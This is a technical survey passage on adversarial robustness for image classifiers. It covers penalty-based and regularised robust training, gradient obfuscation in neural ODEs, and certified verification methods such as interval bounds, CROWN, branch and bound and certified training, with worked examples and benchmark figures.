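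Subtracting the penalty lowers the second derivative of the attacker's objective by 2γ in every direction. If the second derivative of the loss never exceeds M, and 2γ is larger than M, the objective is strongly concave. It then has a single peak, which gradient ascent approaches at a steady rate.

For a loss of z² with z₀ = 1 and γ = 4, the attacker maximises z² − 4(z − 1)². The slope of this objective is 8 − 6z, so it peaks at z = 4/3, where its value is 16/9 − 4/9 = 4/3. Gradient ascent from z = 1 with a step size of 0.1 passes through 1.2, 1.28 and 1.312, and each step removes 60% of the remaining distance to the peak. If γ is below 1, the loss grows faster than the penalty and the objective has no maximum.

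In training, Sinha and colleagues take 15 gradient ascent steps from each clean image and then update the weights at the point they reach. This is close to PGD training, with the penalty replacing the projection. Having a single peak also avoids the problem with Danskin's theorem, because no two perturbations can tie for the worst. Sinha and colleagues prove that the weights converge as fast as in ordinary smooth training, up to an error that depends on how precisely the inner search finds the peak. The weights converge to a stationary point of the average surrogate, which may not be the best set of weights.

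### What the penalty method guarantees

The guarantee covers shifts of the whole distribution of inputs. The attacker may move some inputs far and others hardly at all, provided that the average squared distance is at most ρ. (Formally, ρ limits a Wasserstein distance, the cost of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another.) By the definition of φ, the loss at any point x is at most φ(θ, x₀) + γ‖x − x₀‖². Averaging over the inputs gives, for every γ,

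worst average loss ≤ γρ + average of φ(θ, x₀)

With the best choice of γ, the two sides are equal. In the example above, ρ = 1/9 gives 4/9 + 4/3 = 16/9, which is exactly the loss at z = 4/3. For ρ = 1/4, the same γ gives 2.33, slightly above the true worst case of 2.25, while γ = 3 gives exactly 2.25.

The inequality holds as it stands for a fixed test set. Extending it to unseen data adds a statistical error term that shrinks with more training data but grows with the network's complexity. Sinha and colleagues concede that this term may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots.

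The inequality also bounds only the average loss, whereas a certificate usually concerns the prediction for one input. It still limits errors, because cross-entropy is at least ln 2, about 0.69, whenever the model is wrong. If the bound on the average loss were 0.07, the attacker could cause errors on at most about 10% of the test inputs, but the bound would not identify which ones.

The method requires a loss that is smooth in the input and a small budget. The first condition rules out ReLUs. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst case for ReLU networks is NP-hard, and they use the ELU, a smoother relative, instead. The second condition is needed to keep the objective strongly concave. In their main MNIST experiment it was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, but when they halved γ, which allows larger perturbations, this failed for more than 10%. Without strong concavity,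 gradient ascent can stop below the true maximum. The computed φ is then too low, and the supposed upper bound may be too low as well. They write that for large budgets the method becomes a heuristic like the others.

The MNIST tests fit this account. At small budgets the network kept at least 99% clean accuracy and withstood PGD better than networks trained with PGD, in both the l2 and l-infinity norms. At large budgets it did worse than networks trained against l-infinity attacks. The theory doesn't apply to a squared l-infinity penalty, because that penalty doesn't add curvature in every direction.

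### Penalising curvature

A penalty on distance relies on the network being smooth. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) instead trained the network to have a less curved loss, having noticed that adversarial training does this as a side effect. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, an ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After some further training on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The further training made the network harder to fool, but it also made the one-step attack nearly as effective as the 20-step one.

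They also analysed why curvature should matter, by treating the loss near an input as a quadratic function. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the prediction, g the gradient, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. The shortest successful perturbation r then satisfies

‖r‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the right-hand side is close to 1 when the curvature is close to zero. It falls to 0.5 at ν = 4 and to 0.33 at ν = 12, even though the gradient at the input is the same. The bound is exact when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature, and after adversarial fine-tuning the cosine between those directions averaged 0.90. A real loss is not quadratic, so the formula helps explain why higher curvature tends to reduce robustness, but it does not certify robustness.

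Their regulariser, CURE, adds to the ordinary loss the term

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

where z is the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1, and h is a small distance. Comparing gradients at two separate points matters for ReLU networks, whose scores are exactly linear in tiny regions but can bend over longer distances. The term costs two gradient computations, and 20 epochs of fine-tuning were enough.

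On a wide CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, CURE reached 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.4% under 20-step PGD, about four points less on each than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for gradient masking with longer PGD runs, which lowered accuracy only to 41.1%. Accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs alone. The RobustBench leaderboard later listed CURE at 38.5% under AutoAttack. The original figure was therefore about three points too high, but most of the reported robustness remained under AutoAttack.

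### Penalising departures from a straight line

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the failure of the linear approximation across the whole budget. Leave out θ and y for brevity, and write g for the gradient at the clean image. The change in loss under a perturbation δ splits exactly into two parts:

L(x + δ) − L(x) = δ·g + [ L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·g ]

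The first part is what the gradient predicts, and the bracket is the error of that prediction. Let m be the largest absolute value the bracket takes anywhere within the budget. Then

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·g| + m

and under an l-infinity budget the first term is at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. For the loss z² at z = 1 with a budget of 1/3, the gradient term is 2/3 and m is 1/9. The bound on the loss is 1 + 2/3 + 1/9 = 16/9, again the exact worst case.

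Both terms have to be small. If a defence only flattens the gradient at the clean image, the loss may still rise further away. This rise would show up in m, but a gradient attack starting at the image might never reach it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the same warning about methods that only impose small gradients.

The local linearity regulariser (LLR) of Qin and colleagues adds both quantities to the training loss, each with its own weight. The bound is a theorem, but computing m requires another maximisation over the budget, which training approximates with a few gradient steps. This estimate can be lower than the true value, so the trained network has no certificate. The practical advantage is that training needs very few of these steps.

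Qin and colleagues showed this by varying the number of PGD steps in training on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with one or two steps produced a jagged loss, with m around 10, and 0.0% accuracy under their strongest attack. With four or more steps, m fell to around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. Two-step training with only the linearity term gave 44.5% accuracy.

They then compared four methods on the same wide network, using softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. The multi-targeted attack, which searches separately for each wrong class, is the stronger of the two attacks.

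| Training | Clean accuracy | Under untargeted attack | Under multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training leads under the weaker attack but falls to third under the stronger one. LLR loses only 2.1 points, which Qin and colleagues attribute to its straighter loss surface. But TRADES loses even less, so an explicit linearity penalty isn't the only way to get this stability. RobustBench lists LLR at 52.8% under AutoAttack, the same as the original result to one decimal place.

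On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, LLR with two inner steps kept 47.0% accuracy, against 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps, and it trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. These accuracies were measured on only 1,000 test images with the weaker attack, because running a separate search for each of the 1,000 classes would have taken days. At 16/255 no method kept more than 8% accuracy, and Qin and colleagues found that perturbations of this size superimposed visible parts of other objects on the images.

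### Convex training of two-layer networks

For a very small class of networks, a reformulation removes the local optima. A two-layer ReLU network with one output adds up terms of the form aⱼ · max(0, uⱼ·x). Its training problem isn't convex, because the weights multiply one another and the units switch on and off. But a unit has only finitely many possible on/off patterns over a finite training set, and in 2020 Pilanci and Ergen used this to rewrite ordinary training as a convex problem.

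The convex formulation gives each pattern separate weight vectors for positive and negative contributions to the output, and requires each vector to agree with its pattern. The output is then linear in the weights. With a standard penalty on the size of the weights and enough hidden units, the optimum of the convex problem equals the global optimum of the original one.

Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi extended the idea to adversarial training in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022). They require every pattern to hold under every allowed perturbation. For a unit that is on at x, an l-infinity budget turns this into

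v·x ≥ ε‖v‖₁

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v. No unit can then switch, so the network responds linearly to the perturbation and the inner maximum has the same closed form as for a linear classifier. With a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches 1 and rises linearly below that, the whole min-max problem is convex.

The claim is narrower than "globally optimal robust training". Forbidding units to switch excludes some networks that might have done better, so the optimum is only an upper bound on the lowest worst-case loss an unrestricted network could reach. The claim also applies only to the training inputs, and a perturbation of a new image can still switch units.

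The number of possible patterns limits the size of the problems this method can handle. A thousand training points in general position in ten dimensions can produce about 5 × 10²¹ patterns. Bai and colleagues therefore use a random sample of patterns, which makes the result approximate, and each iteration of their faster solver still takes quadratic time. The adversarial version handles regression and two-class problems using networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than the deep ten-class networks on RobustBench.

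### The optimiser's own preference in linear models

Ordinary training sometimes already solves a robust problem. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, infinitely many weight vectors do so, and the optimiser determines which one training approaches. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) defines the maximally robust classifier as the one that classifies every training point correctly under the largest possible perturbation size ε. For linear models, this is the classifier with the widest margin, measured in the norm that limits the attack.

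Combined with an earlier theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues on steepest descent with an exponential loss, this equivalence implies that gradient descent converges in direction to the classifier that is maximally robust in the l2 norm. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, does the same for l-infinity. Sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by an equal amount, does it for l1, the sum of the absolute changes to the input.

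Two training points are enough to show the effect, a positive example at (3, 1) and a negative one at (−3, −1), with a classifier that has no offset. When the weights start at zero, the gradient always points along (3, 1), so each optimiser keeps to one direction. The table gives the size, in each norm, of the smallest perturbation that brings a training point to the decision boundary.

| Optimiser | Direction of the weights | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
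|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1) | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) | 3.33 | 3.16 | 2.50 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Each optimiser gives the best result in its own norm, and training requires no attacks and no choice of ε. Adversarial training can fail to find the best classifier even at the right ε, because it minimises the average loss, which can be lower when one point is misclassified and the rest are classified more confidently.

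The theorem applies in the limit of training on separable data, and it guarantees robustness only at the training points. The largest attainable ε may also be too small to matter. Extensions cover gradient descent on deep linear networks and linear convolutional networks. The convolutional networks become robust to perturbations whose strength is bounded at each spatial frequency. The optimiser's bias is not enough to make ordinary deep classifiers robust, since PGD fools them on almost every image.

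### Stabilised neural differential equations

A residual network, the usual design for image classifiers, computes each layer's output by adding a correction to its input. This resembles one step of a numerical method for solving a differential equation. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) builds on this resemblance by passing the features through a numerical solver. If the equation is stable, nearby inputs should stay close together, so the classifier may be robust without adversarial training.

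Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, built such a network and then showed that its robustness was mostly an illusion. Without the nonlinearity, their block solves

dx/dt = −Wᵀz,  dz/dt = Wx

for two sets of features x and z that share the weights W. The rate of change of ‖x‖² + ‖z‖² is 2(−x·Wᵀz + z·Wx), which is zero, so the block cannot magnify a perturbation. For the nonlinear version they state a stability theorem, under which sufficiently close inputs give outputs within any chosen distance, however long the equation runs.

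The theorem doesn't quantify "sufficiently close", so it doesn't show that a budget of 8/255 is small enough. It also assumes a small positive damping term, but this term is zero in the experiments.

The results under PGD were still striking. SONet uses the stable blocks throughout, while SOBlock uses one only as the first layer of an ordinary residual network. Neither had adversarial training. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack uses gradients of the difference between class scores instead of gradients of cross-entropy. The perturbation budget is 0.031, or about 8/255.

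| Network | Clean | 20-step PGD | 1,000-step PGD | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| Residual network with TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

Under 20-step PGD, SOBlock is 17 points more accurate than TRADES, and its clean accuracy is also far higher. It stays ahead even when PGD runs for 1,000 steps. But CW succeeds on every image, and SPSA, which has no access to gradients, does far more damage than PGD. Against the TRADES network, SPSA is much weaker than PGD, as expected of an attack with less information.

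Huang and colleagues traced the effect to the solver. Adaptive solvers estimate their own error and adjust the length of their steps, so a change to the input also changes the sequence of computations. Under 20-step PGD, SOBlock in a larger network kept 71.2% accuracy with an adaptive solver and 0% with either of two fixed-step solvers, at similar clean accuracy. An ordinary neural ODE without the stabilising design showed the same contrast, 42.7% against 0%, so the stability of the equation cannot be what stopped PGD.

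Exactly how the solver does this is less certain. Huang and colleagues argue that the solver's varying step lengths disturb the gradients, and that a looser error tolerance disturbs them more. Accuracy rose with the tolerance for one solver, but not consistently for two others. The CW attack also backpropagates through the adaptive solver and succeeds, so the choice of loss must matter as well.

LLR and SOBlock both score well under a short PGD attack, but for opposite reasons. LLR makes the loss surface easy to search. The gradient at the image predicts the loss across the perturbation budget, so a stronger attack finds little that a weak one missed. SOBlock's gradients lead PGD away from adversarial examples that still exist, and an attack that uses a different loss finds them all. But a model that is easy to search is not necessarily robust. Linear classifiers are the easiest to search,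 and an attack can still fool them on almost every image.

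## Bounding the worst case with intervals and convex relaxations

The linearity bound of Qin and colleagues gives no certificate in practice, because a search can underestimate its error term. A certificate needs a calculation that never understates the damage, though it may overstate it. Such a calculation puts a lower bound on the margin, here the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. If this bound is above zero for every rival class, no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction.

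A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to compare the methods. Its margin is

y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The clean input is x = 0, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −1 and 1. Since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, the true minimum is 0.5, reached at both ends of the range, so the prediction is robust. A general method has to prove this without using that identity.

### Why exact verification is hard

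Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. No known algorithm for such problems avoids exponential running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof turns 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy them all.

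With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

outputs 1 if that clause fails and 0 if it holds. One such unit per clause gives a sum that is zero only when every clause holds. The network's inputs can also take fractional values, so each variable needs two more units, which compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). Between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only at the two ends. An input that makes both sums zero therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution, and a fast exact verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

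One benchmark in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, contains 100 such networks with 2 to 100 variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four of the 13 tools solved all 100. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many particular networks are much easier.

Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns either a proof or a counterexample. As Brau and colleagues point out, it can also use binary search to find the largest budget at which a prediction holds. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown". It usually solves a relaxation, which lets the network's units take some combinations of values that no real input produces. The minimum over this larger set can't be above the true minimum. Tighter relaxations admit fewer impossible combinations but generally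 take longer to solve.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest relaxation. It computes a range for every unit, one layer at a time. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the usual form, which stores each range as a centre μ and a radius r. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of each range. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

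In the example, the hidden units receive x and −x, which both range from −1 to 1. After the ReLU, both range from 0 to 1, with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The margin then has centre 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the IBP bounds on it are −0.5 and 1.5. Because the lower bound is negative, IBP cannot prove that the margin stays positive.

A margin of −0.5 is impossible because both hidden units would have to output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. IBP ignores that the two units depend on the same input. In a deep network, it loses this dependence at every layer, so the ranges can become very wide.

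### The triangle relaxation and linear bounds

A ReLU is unstable if its input a can have either sign within the budget, so that its lower limit l is negative and its upper limit u is positive. Stable units are linear and need no relaxation. For an unstable unit with output h, the tightest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph is a triangle:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ a,  h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper edge is (a + 1)/2. In the example this gives

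ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2  and  ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding the two cancels x and leaves a sum of at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5, which is the true minimum. The triangles give the exact bound here because they keep x as a variable that both units share.

Using a triangle for every unstable unit turns finding the lowest margin into a linear program, which standard solvers can solve in polynomial time. But the program is large for large networks, and it requires the limits l and u for every hidden unit. Computing the tightest limits takes two more linear programs per unit.

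CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), needs no solver. It bounds each unstable ReLU with one line above and one below. The upper line is the edge of the triangle, and the lower line gives h ≥ sa for some slope s between 0 and 1. CROWN works backwards from the margin, replacing each unit with its upper line if its weight is negative and its lower line if its weight is positive. This produces a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin, and its minimum has the same closed form as for a linear classifier. In the example, both weights are negative, so CROWN uses the two upper lines and also gets 0.5.

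The choice of slope matters wherever CROWN uses the lower lines, for instance when it bounds y from above by 1.5 − s₁x + s₂x. Equal slopes give 1.5, the true maximum, but s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0 give 2.5. CROWN uses slope 1 if u is larger than −l and slope 0 otherwise. A later version, α-CROWN, improves the slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the ascent early only loosens the bound.

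### The dual network

Wong and Kolter used a different method, linear programming duality, to derive a closely related bound in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2018). Every linear program that minimises one quantity has a dual program that maximises another, and any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a lower bound on the original minimum. They showed that a single backward pass through the network, in which each unstable ReLU becomes a multiplication by u/(u − l), produces such a point.

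The pass for the example starts with a weight of −1 on each hidden unit. Multiplying by u/(u − l) = 1/2 leaves −1/2 on each, so the weight on the input x is (−1/2)(1) + (−1/2)(−1) = 0. The upper edge of each triangle has a constant term of 1/2, so the two units lower the constant from 1.5 to 0.5. Since the weight on x is zero, the attacker can't lower the bound further by changing x, and the result is again 0.5.

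The backward pass consists of differentiable network operations, so training can adjust the weights to raise the bound. Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network on MNIST this way and proved that no l-infinity perturbation of size up to 0.1 could raise its test error above 5.8%.

### Semidefinite bounds

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), described the ReLU exactly with quadratic constraints:

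h ≥ 0,  h ≥ a,  h(h − a) = 0

The last condition forces h to equal either 0 or a. They then replaced each product of two variables with a new variable and collected these in a matrix. A matrix of actual products would have rank 1, but that condition is not convex, so the relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of the variables has a negative square.

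For the example, call the hidden outputs h₁ and h₂. Let S be the sum of the entries that stand for h₁² and h₂², and C the entry that stands for h₁h₂. The constraints imply

S² ≤ S − 2C  and  (h₁ + h₂)² ≤ S + 2C

Together they give (h₁ + h₂)² ≤ 2S − S², which is never more than 1. The margin is again at least 0.5, and this calculation didn't need l and u for the hidden units.

Entries such as C link pairs of units, which separate triangles can't do. However, the matrix has a row for every unit, so its size grows with the square of the network's width, and the problem becomes impractical to solve for large networks. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, trained a network with one hidden layer against a different semidefinite bound and certified that its MNIST error stayed below 35% at a budget of 0.1. Wong and Kolter's 5.8%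 came from a deeper, convolutional network, so the gap between the two results reflects the networks as well as the bounds.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Better approximations to the triangle relaxation may not give much better certificates. Salman, Yang and colleagues tested how much they could help in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They showed that CROWN, the dual network and many similar methods all approximate one convex problem, which relaxes every unit separately and as tightly as possible. They also proved that under mild conditions this problem and its dual have the same optimum, so moving to the dual cannot give a tighter bound.

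They then solved the convex problem exactly for ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both normally and for robustness. They used linear programs to bound every hidden unit and the final margin, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The exact optimum did not significantly narrow the gap between fast relaxed verifiers and exact ones. Most of the looseness therefore comes from relaxing the units one at a time, and a better solver cannot remove it.

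The same problem arises in a small variation on the example, where two hidden units both compute ReLU(x) and the output is the first minus the second, which is always zero. At x = 0 the triangle allows each unit any value between 0 and 0.5. The first can therefore be 0 while the second is 0.5, which makes the output −0.5. The triangle can't be made tighter, so removing the error requires a constraint that links the two units or a split of the problem.

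The barrier does not apply to exact methods or to semidefinite relaxations, which link units. Recent verifiers also add cutting planes, extra inequalities that can involve several units at once.

### Branch and bound

Splitting the input range works even with intervals, the crudest bound. If x lies between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(−x) is exactly 0, so intervals place the margin between 0.5 and 1.5. The half from −1 to 0 gives the same result by symmetry. Both lower bounds are positive, which proves that the margin is positive over the whole range. Intervals could not prove this without the split.

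Branch and bound repeats this idea:

1. Run an attack such as PGD. If it succeeds, stop with a counterexample.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, stop with a proof.
3. Otherwise pick an unstable unit and split the problem into one part where its input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The unit is linear in each part.
4. Bound both parts, discard any with a positive bound, and keep splitting the rest until none remain or time runs out.

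Once every unit has a fixed sign, the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact minimum. The method is therefore complete, but k unstable units can require up to 2ᵏ parts. For networks with only a few inputs, splitting the input range often works better than splitting the units.

α,β-CROWN, which came first in VNN-COMP 2026, uses CROWN with adjustable slopes for step 2 and bounds many parts at once on a graphics processor. The β in its name stands for multipliers that bring the splits into the bound. Suppose the linear bound for the part where x ≥ 0 is 0.2 + x. Over the original range its minimum is −0.8, at x = −1, which lies outside this part. Subtracting βx, with β at least zero, never raises the expression where x ≥ 0, so the minimum of 0.2 + x − βx over the original range is still a valid bound for this part. With β = 1 it rises to 0.2.

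The competition also suggests how much branching adds. One entrant, SuperSimple, runs PGD and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. On ACAS Xu, a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, SuperSimple proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. On the CIFAR-100 networks, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The CIFAR-100 result exaggerates the difference, because the benchmark's designers had removed every case that plain CROWN could prove.

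The difficulty of proving robustness also depends on how a network computes its function. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network to have more unstable units while computing exactly the same function, so the network's robustness is unchanged but harder to prove.

### Training on the bound

Branch and bound alone can't certify an adversarially trained network of useful size. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, gave a verifier up to 600 seconds per image on such networks. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, one network had 88.2% clean accuracy and 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the 500 images tried. At 8/255, another network had 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified none. Some of the uncertified images may have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed, but the verifier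 probably ran out of time on most of them.

Certified training computes lower bounds on all the margins and uses them in the loss instead of the real margins. The resulting verified loss is never below the true worst-case loss, so certified training minimises an upper bound on that loss, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound.

The verified loss is hard to minimise from the start of training because the intervals grow very wide in an untrained network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), began with the clean loss and gradually shifted to the verified loss while raising the perturbation budget from zero. This took hundreds of passes over the data. Later work shortened the schedule with better initial weights, an extra penalty and batch normalisation.

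### Why looser bounds often train better

Networks trained on intervals often end up with higher certified accuracy than networks trained on tighter relaxations, even though one would expect a tighter bound to give a better training signal. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues investigated this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022) and identified two properties besides tightness that affect training.

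The first is continuity, which interval bounds have and CROWN's bounds lack. Suppose a ReLU unit has output h and an input a that ranges from −1 to u. Under CROWN's rule, its lower line is h ≥ 0 if u is 0.99 and h ≥ a if u is 1.01. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the lower bound on the unit's output from 0 to −1, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. With intervals, the lower bound stays at 0.

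The other property is sensitivity, or how erratically the bound responds to changes in the weights. In CROWN and the dual network, the slope u/(u − l) depends on earlier limits, which depend on earlier slopes. This makes the final bound a complicated function of the weights, and a gradient step that should improve it may not. Interval bounds depend on the weights more simply.

Jovanović and colleagues tested several relaxations and found that these properties could explain the lower certified accuracy of the tighter ones. Their attempts to improve one property often made another worse. Balauca, Müller and colleagues later gave more direct evidence in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2025). They averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps, and tight relaxations could then outperform intervals. This suggests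 that tight relaxations had done worse because they made the loss harder to optimise, and that tightness itself does no harm.

Training on interval bounds lowers clean accuracy. In the two-ReLU network, the interval bound is one point below the true minimum because both units depend on x. The verified loss penalises the network for this gap even though its prediction is robust. Training therefore favours weights that keep interval bounds tight, which excludes many useful functions.

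### Mixing attacks with bounds

More recent methods use branch and bound to prove the trained network robust, because intervals alone won't. Training only has to produce a network that is easy enough to verify, so the training loss can lie between the adversarial loss, which underestimates the worst case, and the interval loss, which overestimates it.

MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2024), takes a weighted average:

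(1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · interval loss

In the two-ReLU example, an attack finds the true worst margin of 0.5, which gives a cross-entropy of about 0.47. The interval bound of −0.5 gives about 0.97. With α = 0.1, the combined loss is 0.52, so loose intervals still raise the loss, but by much less than when the interval bound is used alone.

SABR (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, *Certified Training: Small Boxes are All You Need*, 2023) shrinks the region instead. It runs PGD to find a perturbation, places a small box around it, and propagates intervals through the network for that box only. If PGD finds x = 1 in the example, a box one tenth the size of the full region covers 0.8 to 1. Only one hidden unit is active there, and intervals give the exact minimum of 0.5. The small box leaves out most of the allowed perturbations, so a low SABR loss is not a certificate.

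Both methods have a parameter that moves the loss smoothly from adversarial training to interval training. De Palma and his co-authors call this property expressivity and found it crucial for the best results. Moving the loss towards interval training makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate on clean images.

In De Palma's 2026 paper, the network also learns to imitate the internal features of a second, adversarially trained network, called the teacher. At 2/255, this raised average clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, even though a verifier can prove almost nothing about the teacher. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one percentage point and certified accuracy hardly changed.

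### Comparisons with equal tuning

*CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) found that newer training methods improve on older ones by considerably less than published results had suggested. It gave all the methods the same training schedule, the same verifier and systematic tuning, and almost every one exceeded its published results. At 8/255, the results suggested that all the methods converge to about the same certified accuracy.

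CTBench tuned each method towards a single result, often favouring certified accuracy over clean accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, instead looked for the best combinations of the two. They ran each of four methods 300 times per benchmark and kept the networks that no other network beat on both measures.

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR and MTL-IBP produced all the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy, with SABR generally ahead on clean accuracy and MTL-IBP slightly ahead on certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP, an older method that combines intervals with CROWN, gained nearly six points of clean accuracy over its best published results. At 8/255, all four methods produced some of the best combinations, and plain interval training from 2018 was among the best where clean accuracy mattered more. Kaulen and colleagues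 conclude that progress at this larger budget has stalled.

They also followed the field's custom of tuning on the test images. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, every set of results got worse. They take this to mean that earlier papers substantially overestimated performance on new images. The networks may also have had less data to learn from, since the held-out images made up 20% of the training set, and this could explain part of the drop.

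### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

For VNN-COMP 2026, Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train the field's standard seven-layer convolutional network and a wider version of it. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
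| 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255, the undecided images leave the standard network's robust accuracy between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wide network's between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two, and its lower certified accuracy may only mean that it is harder to verify. De Palma's averages over six training runs, 64.4% certified at 2/255 and 35.1% at 8/255, are close to the best figures in the table.

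At 8/255 the verifier settled almost every case. A perfect verifier could raise the standard network's certified accuracy by at most 1.3 points, so its low certified accuracy is due to the network rather than loose proofs. Certifiability also comes with a much larger loss of clean accuracy at this budget. De Palma compared a certified network with its adversarially trained teacher, which had the same architecture, and found that the teacher's clean accuracy was 6.7 points higher at 2/255 and 23 points higher at 8/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at the larger budget, where networks designed to limit their Lipschitz constant give better results.

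### How large a network can be verified

The ACAS Xu benchmark shows how far verification has progressed since the work of Katz and colleagues. Its 45 networks each have five inputs and 300 hidden units. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties with a limit of about two minutes per property. The table gives results for α,β-CROWN on networks of different sizes.

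| Networks | Parameters | Properties settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The perfect result for the largest network, VGG-16, depends heavily on which properties the benchmark includes, and proving all 18 doesn't establish a certified accuracy for ImageNet. Some of the properties let the attacker change a single pixel, and others all 150,528 input values. When few pixels can change, most units stay stable and the network is nearly linear over the allowed region.

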